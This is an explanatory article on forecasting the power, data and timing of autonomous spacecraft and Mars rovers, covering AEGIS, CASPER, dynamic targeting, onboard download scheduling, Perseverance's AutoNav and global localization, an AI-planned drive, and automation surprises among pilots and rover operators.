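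The computing time is less certain. JPL reports that a full AEGIS run takes 150 to 450 seconds, rising almost linearly with the number of targets found. A view crowded with rocks can therefore keep the rover active up to five minutes longer than a bare one before the laser fires. By the rule of thumb from the Curiosity study, five minutes of activity uses about 17 watt-hours, which a team can easily reserve.

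AEGIS uses few resources, which probably helps explain why the teams use it so much, often right after a drive. By 11 May 2026 it had selected 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for Perseverance. In one Perseverance campaign of 83 sols, 45 of 48 plans included AEGIS, and in 35 of them it selected at least half of the laser's targets. The measurements have little effect on the battery, but they can change later plans considerably. In one case JPL describes, the measurements showed that the local rocks lacked the chemistry the scientists wanted, so the team drove on without taking a sample.

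### Replacing whole images

Earth Observing One, a NASA satellite launched in November 2000, could replace entire observations. *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, by Sherwood, Chien and colleagues, describes the software that flew on it from January 2004. Controllers on the ground sent a list of targets with priorities. After each image, the software checked for a particular kind of event, for instance by counting hot pixels on a volcano and comparing the count with that from an earlier image.

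If it found fresh lava, it marked the image for downlink and could request another observation from CASPER, the onboard planner. If it found nothing new, or too many clouds, it could discard the image and request the next target on the list. CASPER then had to check the pointing, power and storage for the new observation and add any calibration images required.

The satellite's computer was too small to plan a full week in detail, because a normal week had over 100 observations and each one expanded into more than 78 activities. CASPER therefore made a rough plan for the week, which allowed at most one observation per orbit, and worked out the details only for the next 24 hours. The rough plan was still useful for forecasting because its limit on observations also limited the number of images, so even a week of constant eruptions could not double the camera's workload.

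CASPER took about 8 minutes to plan each observation, and according to Tech Briefs, analyzing an image and responding took about an hour. To save computing time, the engineers replaced some flexible durations with fixed ones. For example, the camera's heater needed 30 to 60 seconds, and CASPER always allowed 60. This wasted a little time but made the plan easier to predict. An early version of the executive made the spacecraft's behavior harder to predict. It ran so many checks that commands went out late, so the instrument stayed on too long and recorded more data than planned.

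The executive still checked before every command that there was enough power and battery energy. If CASPER's forecast was too optimistic, the satellite would lose an observation instead of draining its battery.

Downlink was harder to forecast than power. In the volcano, ice and flood experiments, the satellite acquired 97,350 megabytes of data and returned 837, or about 1 in 116. That average is a poor basis for booking ground stations, because an event that makes the software return a whole image uses as much downlink as about 116 average images.

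### Looking ahead along the orbit

An hour is too long if the satellite has to respond before it passes the target. Dynamic targeting shortens the response to about a minute by looking at the ground ahead. In *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6*, Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues (2025) compare this approach with rejecting bad images after they are taken. Both save storage and downlink, but looking ahead also saves the time and energy of turning toward a cloudy target.

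The method ran on CogniSAT-6, a small satellite 500 kilometers up, in tests between July and September 2025. The satellite tilts its camera forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographs ground that it will cross 60 to 90 seconds later. It then starts turning back while a neural network marks the clouds in the picture. The software adds up the cloud in each strip along the track and picks the clearest window. It then looks up the sideways angle for that window in a table supplied from the ground. The table corrects for the Earth's rotation, which can move the target by almost 42 kilometers in 90 seconds.

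The forecast for this test is fairly simple because the satellite takes one image ahead and one below, and the clouds affect only the angle of the second. Engineers can check every angle in the table before uplink. If the software is also allowed to cancel cloudy scenes, as Chien and colleagues propose for other uses, the number of images depends on the weather too.

JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025) describes a proposed radar that would stay pointed at storm clouds for six to eight minutes as the spacecraft passes over. Storms would make the radar's power use harder to forecast, because it could differ greatly between a calm orbit and a stormy one.

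JPL also mentions a plan for one satellite to alert others behind it, so their power and data use would depend on what the first one saw. Chien says the planned demonstration would involve up to 50 assets over three years. In such a network, a single storm could trigger many observations at once.

### How much to reserve

Suppose a satellite has three chances to look for storms before its next downlink. Each time, it has a 20 percent chance of finding one. If it finds one, it records 50 megabits, and otherwise it records nothing. How much of the downlink should the team reserve for storm data?

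The safest answer is the worst case, 150 megabits. The team could instead reserve the expected volume, which is 3 × 0.2 × 50 = 30 megabits. Or it could decide how often it will accept an overrun, say 1 percent of the time, and reserve the smallest volume that keeps to this limit. If the three chances are independent, the probability of k recordings is

P(k) = C(3, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8³⁻ᵏ

where C(3, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the three slots.

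| Recordings | Data | Probability | Chance that this much downlink is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 Mbit | 51.2% | 51.2% |
| 1 | 50 Mbit | 38.4% | 89.6% |
| 2 | 100 Mbit | 9.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 150 Mbit | 0.8% | 100% |

Reserving 100 megabits stays within the 1 percent limit and frees a third of the worst-case amount for other data. The expected volume of 30 megabits is too small for even one 50-megabit recording, so reserving that amount would fall short whenever the satellite finds anything, which is 48.8 percent of the time. Averages are more useful for forecasting a month's total, because busy and quiet days partly cancel out.

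The saving grows with the number of slots. With 30 independent slots instead of three, the worst case is 1,500 megabits and the expected volume is 300. If the team reserves 550 megabits, 37 percent of the worst case, it will have enough 99 percent of the time.

This calculation assumes the slots are independent, but storms are often larger than one image. In the extreme case, either one storm covers all three slots or there is no storm. Each slot still triggers 20 percent of the time, and the expected volume is still 30 megabits. But every storm now produces 150 megabits, so a reservation of 100 megabits fails one time in five instead of one in 125.

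In a more realistic case between these two, a storm system covers the region one day in eight. Each slot has a 90 percent chance of triggering on those days and a 10 percent chance on other days, so the average is again 20 percent.

| How the triggers are related | Expected data | Chance that 50 Mbit is enough | Chance that 100 Mbit is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30 Mbit | 89.6% | 99.2% |
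| Storm system one day in eight | 30 Mbit | 85.4% | 90.8% |
| One storm triggers all three | 30 Mbit | 80% | 80% |

A team needs to know how often the slots trigger together as well as how often each one triggers, because the rate for each slot is the same 20 percent in every row. PIXL's record suggests a similar pattern, since one rock triggered a single long dwell and others used up the whole budget.

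A weather forecast can help if the satellite's triggers depend on the weather. In the middle row, a team that knows when the storm system is coming can reserve 150 megabits on those days and 100 on the others. That averages 106 megabits a day, and the team runs short on fewer than one day in a thousand.

The same arithmetic works for energy, but a shortfall is more serious. Data that misses one pass can usually wait in memory for the next, whereas the battery has to stay above its minimum charge. An extra observation may be harmless after the battery has recharged but dangerous just before its charge is lowest. It therefore seems reasonable to accept some risk of overrun for data but to reserve enough energy for close to the worst case.

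An onboard energy check, like the one on Earth Observing One, lets a team reserve less energy without endangering the battery. But if the software checks only the current charge, early observations can use energy that a more important observation needs later, much as phosphates used up PIXL's dwells. VAMOS, the German satellite experiment, avoids this by accounting for later high-priority work in its thresholds.

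### When the downlink varies too

The example so far assumes that the team knows how much data the pass will carry. During Curiosity's 2015 drive campaign, relay passes sometimes carried far more data than the team predicted, and on one sol they carried less.

Suppose the next pass should carry 150 megabits and routine data need 50, which leaves 100 for storm recordings. With independent triggers, the risk of an overrun is 0.8 percent. But suppose one pass in ten carries only 130 megabits. Two recordings no longer fit on those passes, and the chance of two or more is 10.4 percent. The overall risk more than doubles, to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 10.4, or about 1.8 percent.

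A spacecraft can limit the harm from a downlink shortfall by sending its most important data first. The shortfall then delays the least important data, and operators can be more confident that the most important data will arrive on time.

### Download plans that adapt on board

Engineers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and the space agency CNES, working with Airbus, turned this ranking into a guarantee. Their satellites photograph the Earth and compress the images before storing them. Cloudy images compress more than clear ones, so nobody knows a file's size until the satellite has recorded the image.

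Maillard, Verfaillie and colleagues (2014), in *Building flexible data download schedules for Agile Earth-observing satellites*, explain that ground planners had dealt with unknown image sizes by assuming the maximum size for every image. Such a plan always works but wastes much of each pass. Pralet, Verfaillie and colleagues (2014), in *Satellite Data Download Management with Uncertainty about the Generated Volumes*, studied planning the downloads on board, when the satellite knows the sizes. This uses the passes better, but customers can no longer find out in advance when their images will arrive.

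In *Ground and Onboard Decision-Making on Satellite Data Downloads* (Maillard, Pralet and colleagues, 2015), the ground plans downloads using maximum sizes for high-priority images and expected sizes for the rest. For each high-priority image, the customer chooses a commitment to download it either during a particular pass or no later than that pass. The ground sends the satellite the latest start time for each of these downloads and a ranked list of images that did not fit into the plan.

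Shortly before a group of passes, the satellite goes through the plan in order, using the image sizes now known. It sends a low-priority image only if this leaves enough time for the high-priority ones. If it would otherwise be idle, it tries to send a spare image or moves up a later download.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, a pass lasts 600 seconds and carries 1 megabit per second. Images A and C have high priority and a maximum size of 200 megabits each. Image B has low priority, an expected size of 200 megabits and a maximum of 320. If planners on the ground assumed the maximum for all three, B would not fit. With the expected size for B, the plan is A, B, C, and C must start by second 400. Image A turns out to be 120 megabits, and image D, a spare, is 140.

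| What the satellite knows | What it does |
|---|---|
| B is 180, C is 150 | sends A, B and C by second 450, then D by second 590 |
| B is 300, C is 150 | sends B until second 420, since C is small enough to start as late as 450, then C by 570; D has to wait |
| B is 300, C is not yet recorded | skips B, because C might need 200 seconds; sends A, C and D by second 460 |

The satellite downlinks A and C in every case. The second row shows why comparing B with the limit from the ground isn't enough. That limit assumes the maximum size for C, so if B would exceed it, the software recalculates with C's actual size before rejecting B.

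Maillard and colleagues tested the method in simulations of one day with 1,364 images, using random file sizes between a quarter of the maximum and the maximum. With three ground stations, the satellite added an average of 309 low-priority downloads to the ground's plan, moved 162 forward and removed 64. With 23 stations, it added only 3 because nearly everything was already in the plan. It kept every high-priority commitment in both cases. A simpler method, which only deleted downloads that no longer fitted, lost an average of 2 high-priority images with three stations and 11 with 23.

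The 15 random sets of sizes may not include a day of clear skies, when nearly every file is big. The satellite would still keep the high-priority images on such a day, since the ground has already assumed their maximum sizes, but it would have to drop more of the others. The guarantee covers only file sizes, so even a high-priority image may be late if a station fails or a pass carries less data than the ground calculated.

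The downlink is harder to forecast when the satellite can also change its observations. *An Autonomous Mission Controller for Earth Observing Satellites* (Pralet, Lesire and Jaubert, 2019) presents software that can respond to new cloud forecasts and urgent requests between plans from the ground. An urgent image adds data to the queue and may reduce the time for sending data, because the satellite has to turn its whole body to aim the camera and cannot transmit to a ground station if it turns too far away. The software therefore fixes the times of the images before it plans the downloads. It always puts high-priority requests ahead of low-priority ones, so the forecast for a low-priority image can change whenever another customer sends an urgent request.

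## How is the next day planned when nobody knows where the rover will stop?

Operators can predict a satellite's orbit days ahead, even when it picks its own targets, but a rover that steers itself may stop tens of meters from where the team expected, or an hour early because it found no safe route. Until pictures from the new spot arrive, the team can't plan most of the work that depends on what is nearby.

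### What a drive leaves uncertain

| Unknown before the drive | Next-sol work it affects |
|---|---|
| Position | laser shots and close-up images of chosen rocks, the route of the next drive |
| Heading | aimed images, radio contact, how soon the sun warms the wheel motors |
| Tilt | unstowing the arm, drilling, radio contact |
| Distance covered | observations meant for a particular place along the route |
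| Whether the drive ended early | everything planned for the destination, and the next drive if the team must first find the cause |
| Rocks within reach | grinding, coring, and measurements with the arm's instruments |

Arm work needs the most information. Perseverance often grinds a patch of rock flat before measuring it. Verma and colleagues explain that the team must first check six tool placements for clearance and estimate whether two instruments, PIXL and SHERLOC, will fit afterwards. PIXL has to sit about 2.5 centimeters from the rock and SHERLOC about 5. Engineers can check clearance and fit only with stereo pictures taken from where the rover is parked. They also wait for new pictures between the grinding and the measurements because they cannot predict the new surface closely enough. On sol 562, for example, the rock broke apart.

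Tilt can stop the arm before it reaches a rock. On sols 1235 and 1289, the force on the arm exceeded a limit as it moved into or out of its stowed position. Maimone and colleagues attribute this to a steep tilt combined with cold. The team now has a model that predicts the force from the rover's pitch, roll and arm temperature, but before a drive, the team can only guess the pitch and roll at the place where the rover will stop.

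Heading and tilt affect radio contact because the rover's body can block an antenna or weaken its signal in some directions. Rover drivers can plan a turn to a favorable heading at the end of a drive, but the rover may not make that turn if it stops early.

### How position error grows

Perseverance measures its progress mainly by visual odometry. It takes pictures every meter or so, finds the same terrain features in successive pictures, and calculates its movement from how they shifted. Counting wheel turns would be much less accurate because wheels slip. On one sandy slope of about 20 degrees, slip exceeded 94 percent, so wheels that turned far enough to cover 100 meters would have moved the rover less than 6 meters.

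Visual odometry needs features to track. Maimone and colleagues report that it has worked 99.83 percent of the time, but that one bland 75-meter stretch caused 34 failures, 42 percent of the mission's total up to December 2025. Two drives there ended in faults. For the third, rover drivers let the rover continue as long as visual odometry worked at least once every 20 meters.

Each measurement also has a small error, and these errors add up because each measurement starts from the result of the last. Verma, Nash and colleagues (2024) plot the effect for a drive of 655.8 meters over sols 717 to 719 in *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover*. The rover's own estimate of how wrong its position might be rose steadily from zero to 32.92 meters, or 5 percent of the distance.

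If each one-meter step were off by 5 centimeters in a random direction, the errors would partly cancel, and after 656 steps the total would typically be about 1.3 meters. If the errors were all in the same direction, the total would be 33 meters. The rover's estimate resembles the second case, a sensible precaution because some errors do persist. A one-degree heading error, for example, would put the rover 11 meters to one side after 656 meters. The rover limits heading errors by locating the Sun.

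Actual errors can be much smaller than the estimate. After a 159-meter drive in February 2026, the rover's estimated uncertainty was 8.4 meters, again about 5 percent, but a comparison with an orbital map corrected its position by only 1.27 meters. After a 36-meter drive two weeks later, the correction was 35 centimeters. Two drives are too few to show how cautious the estimate is. The rover uses the estimated uncertainty to judge whether its route is safe, so a cautious estimate can stop a drive.

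### How the rover picks its route

The onboard path planner, AutoNav, builds a map of nearby terrain from stereo images and chooses a way around rocks and steep slopes. Mars Daily reports that AutoNav looks up to 15 meters ahead. For each short move, usually about a meter, it marks a box around every place a wheel might end up, allowing for slip. It rejects the move if a wheel could drop too far or the rover's belly could come too close to the ground.

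AutoNav detects shapes, so it can miss a patch of soft sand. Rover drivers therefore mark dangerous areas on an orbital map as keep-out zones and safe areas as keep-in zones. As the position uncertainty rises, the software enlarges the keep-out zones and shrinks the keep-in zones by the same distance. Suppose a corridor W meters wide runs between two keep-out zones. If the uncertainty is 5 percent of the distance driven, d, then

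usable width = W − 2 × 0.05d = W − 0.1d

A 40-meter corridor narrows to 20 meters after 200 meters of driving and closes at 400. *Censible* (Nash, Dwight and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar case on sol 385, when the enlarged hazards blocked the rover's way through a narrow corridor and the drive ended early. The team can forecast this kind of stop fairly well because it drew the zones and knows roughly how fast the uncertainty grows.

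Distance is also fairly predictable when nothing goes wrong. An AutoNav drive normally ends when its time runs out, and up to December 2025 the rover averaged about 93 meters an hour in this mode. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Breaks Own Rover-Driving Record* (2025) gives the duration of its record 411.7-meter drive as about 4 hours 24 minutes, an average of 94 meters an hour. A team that allows three hours can expect about 280 meters if the rover can keep driving.

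Rough or slippery ground makes that less likely. In August 2024, two drives up a steep slope stopped because AutoNav couldn't find a path. The engineers raised its tilt limit from 20 to 24 degrees after running thousands of simulated drives. AutoNav then found paths, but four of five drives between sols 1251 and 1264 still ended early because the wheels slipped too much. The simulations helped the team choose a limit for the whole region, but they couldn't predict where a particular drive would stop.

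### Planning without fresh pictures

After each drive, the rover takes a full panorama and sends it to Earth. Mapping specialists match it to orbital images to find the rover's exact position. The team sends this position up with the next drive commands, which resets the position uncertainty to zero. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), the process can take a day or more.

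Whether the pictures arrive in time depends partly on the difference between Martian and Earth days. A Martian day is about 40 minutes longer, so data from a relay pass at the same Martian time reach the team about 40 minutes later each day. Suppose the team needs the data by 9:00, and on Monday the data arrive at 7:00. On Thursday they arrive just in time, and on Friday at 9:40, too late for that day's plan. The Martian and Earth clocks line up again after about 36 days. In between, a team that works daytime hours has a run of restricted sols, which it must plan without the latest results.

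Weekends and holidays have a similar effect. The team writes a plan for several sols at once, and nobody on Earth chooses new targets until the plan ends.

The simplest response is to schedule work that needs a chosen target before the drive. On the first sol of a weekend plan, the rover is still parked where it took its last pictures, so the arm can work on rocks that the team has studied. After the drive, the plan can include observations that don't need a chosen target, such as panoramas, weather measurements and pictures of the sky. AEGIS can also pick rocks for the laser. These activities use the time well, but they can't replace measurements that need the arm.

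The team has also shortened the delay after pictures arrive. Checking possible abrasion targets used to take hours, so the team gave it a separate planning cycle and had the rover take close-up pictures in the meantime. Verma and colleagues report that a new tool, Target Wizard, does most of the checks in seconds. The rover now usually abrades in the first cycle after arriving and measures in the second, so the work takes two cycles instead of three.

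Without the close-up pictures, the team has to allow for a sideways error of about 29 millimeters in placing the arm, instead of 11. Few small or rough rocks would pass with that allowance. The team therefore accepted 87 percent confidence instead of 99.7 percent for checks where a mistake would only waste time, which cut the allowance to 17 millimeters. It kept the stricter standard for anything that could damage the rover. The first six abrasions under the new method all succeeded, but that is a small sample, and the team could still choose the longer method for difficult rocks.

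### Driving for several sols

A rover can also drive on every sol of a multi-sol plan. Perseverance first did this on sols 350 to 352 and covered 509.75 meters. NASA's *First Multiple-Sol Drive* explains that this is difficult because the uncertainty grows from one sol to the next and the team has to write and check three sols of driving in one working day. The second drive must also work from wherever the first one ends.

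The usual cutoff time and battery limit still cap the time and energy each drive uses, but the sequence of drives is easier to disrupt. If uncertainty or a fault stops the rover on the first sol, it may have to wait for instructions and miss the remaining drives.

In a made-up example, each of three drives should cover 200 meters and has a 10 percent chance of stopping halfway, which cancels the drives after it.

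| What happens | Chance | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| The first drive stops early | 10% | 100 m |
| The second drive stops early | 9% | 300 m |
| The third drive stops early | 8.1% | 500 m |
| All three finish | 72.9% | 600 m |

The average is 515 meters, compared with 190 meters for one drive. The rover fails to reach its destination more than one time in four, so the team would be wrong to prepare only for that location.

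### Checking a route before uplink

In a December 2025 demonstration, JPL used Claude, an Anthropic AI model that can interpret images, to plan on Earth the routes for two of Perseverance's drives. According to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), human rover planners normally do this job by studying the terrain and setting waypoints, usually no more than 100 meters apart. The rover takes up a new set of instructions at each waypoint.

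Claude looked for features such as boulder fields and sand ripples in orbital pictures and slope data, then produced a continuous path with waypoints. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes a path of about 400 meters through a field of rocks. Before uplink, engineers ran the drive commands through a simulated copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables. Perseverance drove 210 meters on 8 December and 246 meters on 10 December.

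The simulation was meant to show that the commands would work with the flight software. Its forecast of the drive could be only as accurate as its terrain model, and the best orbital pictures, with a resolution of about 25 centimeters, are too coarse to show every rock that could affect a wheel. The rover still compared possible paths as it drove on Mars. NASA's map of the second drive shows the planned and actual routes as separate lines.

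The waypoints therefore gave the general route in advance, and the onboard software settled the details, much as it does when people set the waypoints. The two drives are evidence that the method works, but JPL's account does not compare Claude's route with one by human planners, so they don't show that the method makes the stopping point easier to predict. The method could matter more for long plans, when people have to prepare three sols of driving in a day. Vandi Verma of JPL expects such tools to help with drives of a kilometer or more while reducing operators' workload.

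### Matching rover pictures to an orbital map

On longer drives, the rover also needs a way to correct its position estimate without help from Earth. JPL's engineers developed one called global localization, which does on board what the mapping specialists do on the ground.

The rover finds the Sun to correct its heading, then takes five pairs of stereo pictures that cover the full circle around it. The software evens out their brightness, calculates the distance to each point, and combines the pictures into a view from above. It then slides this view across the orbital map to find the best match. A search of 30 meters in each direction, in steps of 25 centimeters, covers 240 × 240 = 57,600 positions.

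Shadows and lighting differ between the two views, so comparing brightness directly works badly. The method, Censible, instead records whether each pixel is brighter than each of its eight neighbors. If a pixel has a brightness of 120 and its neighbor 100, and dimmer light reduces them to 60 and 50, the comparison gives the same result. The software ignores pixels with no data, such as ground hidden behind a rock. For each position (x, y) on the map, it calculates

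score(x, y) = C(x, y) + αE(x, y)

C is the number of brightness comparisons that disagree, E is the sum of the squared differences in height, and α sets the weight given to height. The position with the lowest score is the best match.

Nash, Dwight and colleagues tested this on all 264 panoramas available from the mission's first two and a half years, using positions from human specialists as the reference.

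| Matching method | Average error | Errors over 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized cross-correlation | 24.97 m | 225 of 264 |
| Mutual information | 24.33 m | 216 of 264 |
| Censible | 0.36 m | 0 of 264 |

Censible's largest error was 1.07 meters. The positions that humans determined are accurate only to about half a meter, so the test could hardly have shown a smaller error.

### From a test to a working system

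Perseverance's main computer is too slow for this work, so the team used a phone processor that the rover had carried to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. In September 2023, the team ran the software on that processor using old pictures, without changing the rover's position. The next stage took much longer, as Nash, Verma and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*. The phone processor has no special protection against radiation, and some of its memory cells had stopped holding their values reliably.

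In January 2025, two runs of a deterministic program on the same pictures gave positions 1 millimeter apart because of faulty hardware. The difference didn't matter for driving, but the safety check required identical results, so the rover rejected both.

The engineers wrote software to avoid the bad memory cells, but new ones kept appearing. They relaxed the check so that two runs could differ by up to 10 centimeters. If a run fails to produce a result, the rover tries again. A copy on Earth can forecast the position well enough for planning, even if it can't reproduce every digit.

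The full system first worked on 2 February 2026, after the 159-meter drive. One attempt failed because an image file was corrupted, and the next two gave identical positions. The rover accepted the result, which reduced the uncertainty in its position from 8.4 meters to 1.5. The system worked again on 16 February. The team was then building the method into its regular planning. The longest distance driven without human review was still 699.9 meters over three sols, a record set before September 2023.

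JPL says the rover can now drive "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth, though the orbital maps stored on board, time, energy and terrain still limit how far it can go. The team plans to run localization only once a sol, after all driving, so uncertainty about the rover's position will grow during each day's drive. If that uncertainty is 5 percent of the distance driven, it would reach about 21 meters on a record-length drive.

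For a three-sol plan, though, the difference is large. Without localization, a 40-meter corridor narrows to nothing after 400 meters of total driving. With localization, each sol starts with an uncertainty of about 1.5 meters, so the corridor is still about 17 meters wide at the end of a 200-meter drive, on the third sol as well as the first. The team can forecast with more confidence that the rover will reach its destination.

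The team does not get the rover's corrected position until the next downlink, and that position does not show which rocks are within reach. An uncertainty of 1.5 meters is also about 50 times the 29 millimeters that engineers allow for when they place the arm, so they will still need pictures before any arm work.

### What longer drives cost

Perseverance passed the Opportunity rover's distance record on 11 October 2026 (NASA, 2026). collectSPACE's *Perseverance Mars rover sets record for distance driven on another world* (2026) gives its total as 45.22 kilometers after 2,006 sols. Perseverance used AutoNav to assess the terrain for more than 90 percent of that distance, while Opportunity and its twin, Spirit, used an early version for about 5 percent of theirs.

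The 90 percent overstates how often the software picked the route, because it includes drives on which the rover mapped the terrain but followed a path set on Earth. According to Maimone and colleagues, the rover could steer around hazards in 75 percent of its driving up to December 2025. For most of the rest, the team knew the path in advance but not how far along it the rover would get.

A longer drive is worth a less informed plan when the rover is between places of interest. Early in 2022, Perseverance drove 5 kilometers in 31 sols to reach its next science area. The team had little reason to examine rocks at each stop, so it lost little by not knowing where the stops would be. Starting drives early on such sols adds distance and barely worsens the next plan, since the rover would have stopped somewhere unfamiliar anyway.

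The choice is harder when the rover is near good rocks. In the example above, the team could spend the first two sols of the weekend on arm work at the current stop and drive only on the third. The rover would then cover 190 meters on average instead of 515, but the team would get two sols of measurements on rocks it has already seen. Either way, on Monday the team would have a panorama from a new stop, provided the last relay pass delivers it. Global localization makes the long drive more likely to finish, but it does not help the team study the unseen rocks along the way.

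## Why are operators surprised by software that does what it was told?

Rough ground can spoil a forecast, but software can also surprise operators who misunderstand how it works, even when it does exactly what its designers intended. Researchers studied this problem in airliners decades before Perseverance used its planner. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) call it an automation surprise when the automatic flight system does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did expect. The term comes from their earlier work with Charles Billings.

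The surprise usually starts with a gap in the crew's mental model, the understanding of the system that they use to predict what it will do next. A mental model can work for years of ordinary flights and still be wrong about a situation that has never come up.

### A simulated flight to San Francisco

*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) tested how well airline pilots understood the flight management system, the computers that fly an airliner along a route the pilots enter. The system has many modes, at least five of them for changing altitude, and the aircraft behaves differently in each.

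Of the twenty pilots who took part, fourteen had experience on the Boeing 737-300 and had flown an average of about 1,000 hours in computerized cockpits. The other six were finishing their training for the aircraft. Each pilot flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers planned events that would expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge, and asked further questions when the pilots were not busy.

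Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route. The unusual situations went much worse.

| Situation | What the system does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot has to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | pushes the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects the automatic throttle | 16 of 20 left out this step when describing the procedure |
| The pilot selects too steep a climb | changes to another mode to keep a safe airspeed | 11 of 20 could not predict this |
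| The pilot starts an automatic approach without first selecting a lower altitude | holds the current altitude | 8 of 20 did this and were surprised that the aircraft did not descend |
| The pilot has to leave approach mode late in the descent | responds to any of three procedures | 3 of 20 knew all three, and 7 knew none |

In a steep climb, the software can change mode without a direct command. It follows the rate of climb the pilot selected until the aircraft is in danger of flying too slowly, then switches to another mode. This is a sensible safety feature, but a pilot who has never learned the rule expects the aircraft to keep climbing at the selected rate.

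Woods and Sarter conclude that surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediately preceding command and gives weak feedback, and its users have gaps in their mental models of it. They also find that crews usually discover the problem from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the displays, for instance when it flies through the altitude where it should have leveled off. In the simulator, the researchers switched off the radio signal that guides the final descent, which made its indicator vanish from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display.

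These results do not show how often surprises happen on ordinary flights, because the researchers deliberately chose rare situations and some of the errors were in what pilots said they would do. Woods and Sarter report that such breakdowns occur only occasionally in service and mostly do no harm. Still, the pilots seem to have been overconfident. They had more trouble than earlier surveys of pilots suggested, and one commented afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Asking operators whether they understand a system is therefore a poor test of their understanding.

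### From the cockpit to the planning room

The Onboard Planner meets the first of these conditions because it makes new schedules without a command from Earth. Feedback is also much slower than in a cockpit. A pilot who sees the aircraft miss its altitude can take over at once, but Perseverance's operators have to wait hours for a summary of each planning run to learn that an activity ran at an unexpected time or not at all.

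Rover operators have advantages that pilots lack. The rover can usually wait safely for the next plan, so a surprise rarely becomes an emergency. Engineers can replay the planning run afterwards and see every step. Most importantly, operators simulate the sol before uplink, whereas a pilot cannot preview what the autopilot will do over the next ten minutes. Operators therefore encounter many surprises on the ground, while they can still change the plan.

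A simulation can correct an operator's forecast without correcting the operator's mental model of the planner. If the simulation shows an arm activity starting at 8:00, the operator learns what happens at the predicted temperature and battery charge. To judge what will happen if the arm is colder, the operator also has to know why the planner chose 8:00.

The planning room also has many more people than a cockpit, and nobody there has to understand everything. Thermal engineers may know why heating takes so long, while science planners know which observations can move. *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century* (Dekker, 2019) contrasts two views of the problem. One looks at what an individual knew and should have known, and the other at how people and machines make sense of a situation together. The second seems to fit Perseverance better, because an operator can be surprised by something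 a colleague could have explained.

Hazelrig and colleagues report that these surprises can shake the confidence of experienced operators. A mistake in a command is usually easy to recognize and correct, but with the planner, the cause of a failure is harder to find and the way back to normal is less obvious. Hazelrig and colleagues say that operators tolerate this "sense of helplessness" only because the planner brings such large benefits.

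### Three surprises on Perseverance

Operators expected the planner to save energy on heating. In a sample schedule from Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, the listed activities use about 430 watt-hours before 8:50 a.m. Warming the wheels and the arm takes 394 of those, enough for roughly two hours of driving.

If an arm activity can start at any time from 8:00 to noon, a person would probably wait for a warmer hour, but the Onboard Planner schedules it for 8:00 if it fits then.

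The team taught operators a rule of thumb, that activities start as early as allowed nine times out of ten, rather than try to make the planner smarter. Hazelrig and colleagues wanted to show operators the system's bias so that they could work with it, and worried that operators would return to fixed sequences if they found its behavior too counterintuitive. The rule is a teaching aid, not a measured rate. Taken literally, it would still leave about two exceptions among the 18 activities operators request on an average sol.

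The second surprise was that the rover sometimes seemed to defy physics, because the heating workarounds were hidden from operators. For example, if a workaround makes a margin negative, the schedule might leave 35 minutes for heating that needs 40. Reich and Chien list some of the special cases that make heating hard to follow. The planner may extend one period of heating across several activities. When the rover goes to sleep during heating, control of the heaters passes from the main computer to another unit. If heating stops early, it is uncertain how far the heat has spread through the hardware.

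No short rule covers all this, so training helps less than it did with early starts. The 737's displays showed the current mode, even if pilots overlooked it or did not know what it meant, but Perseverance's operators could not have found the workarounds by watching their displays more closely.

The third surprise was that activities disappeared from the schedule because heating pushed their start past the end of their allowed window. Operators could prevent this by hand, but Hazelrig and colleagues call the method cumbersome and say teaching everyone to apply it consistently would have been "a nightmare". The ground tools now add the helper activity that starts the heating early.

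Unlike the rule about early starts, this remedy doesn't require operators to understand the problem, which saves time on a short shift. But it also adds something to the plan that nobody asked for, so an operator who has never heard of the helper may wonder why the rover woke up 20 minutes early. The automatic fix makes a lost activity less likely but doesn't improve the operator's mental model.

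Waldram writes that trust grew despite these problems, as operators got used to writing constraints, developers confirmed that the ground tools translated them correctly, and the mission began to save time and energy. According to Connell and colleagues, agreeing on the new process and earning people's trust were often harder than writing the software.

### What operators mean and what the plan contains

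The heating surprised the operators partly because they had not told the planner everything they wanted. They wanted the arm activity done at any time in the morning, but without wasting energy. The plan file contained only the allowed times, so the planner could follow its instructions and still do something they did not want.

Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, studied how Mars operators explain their intentions to each other, to learn how operators might convey those intentions to more autonomous spacecraft. They interviewed ten operators by video for about ten hours in total. Four had worked only on Curiosity and six on both Curiosity and Perseverance, and seven were veterans of Mars missions. Seven had coordinated between teams, five had worked on science and five on engineering, with some having held more than one role.

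The researchers transcribed the interviews, marked the important passages and grouped them by topic. They kept a pattern only if it appeared in at least three contexts. This left 14 functions that people perform during planning, in three groups:

| Group | Share of quotes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging science and engineering | 40% | explaining the purpose of a request, finding compromises, noticing when people are under stress |
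| Keeping the work efficient | 31% | pointing out limits on power or time, narrowing the options |
| Filling gaps in knowledge | 28% | updating people who have been away, clearing up requests that seem to conflict |

Many of these functions depend on conversation. When two requests seem to conflict, someone brings both to the team and asks what each group needs. One participant said, "We struggle with the science to engineering communication", and described thinking hard about how to express what the scientists wanted in a way that engineers would understand. The missions added some of the coordinating roles months after operations began, when the need became clear.

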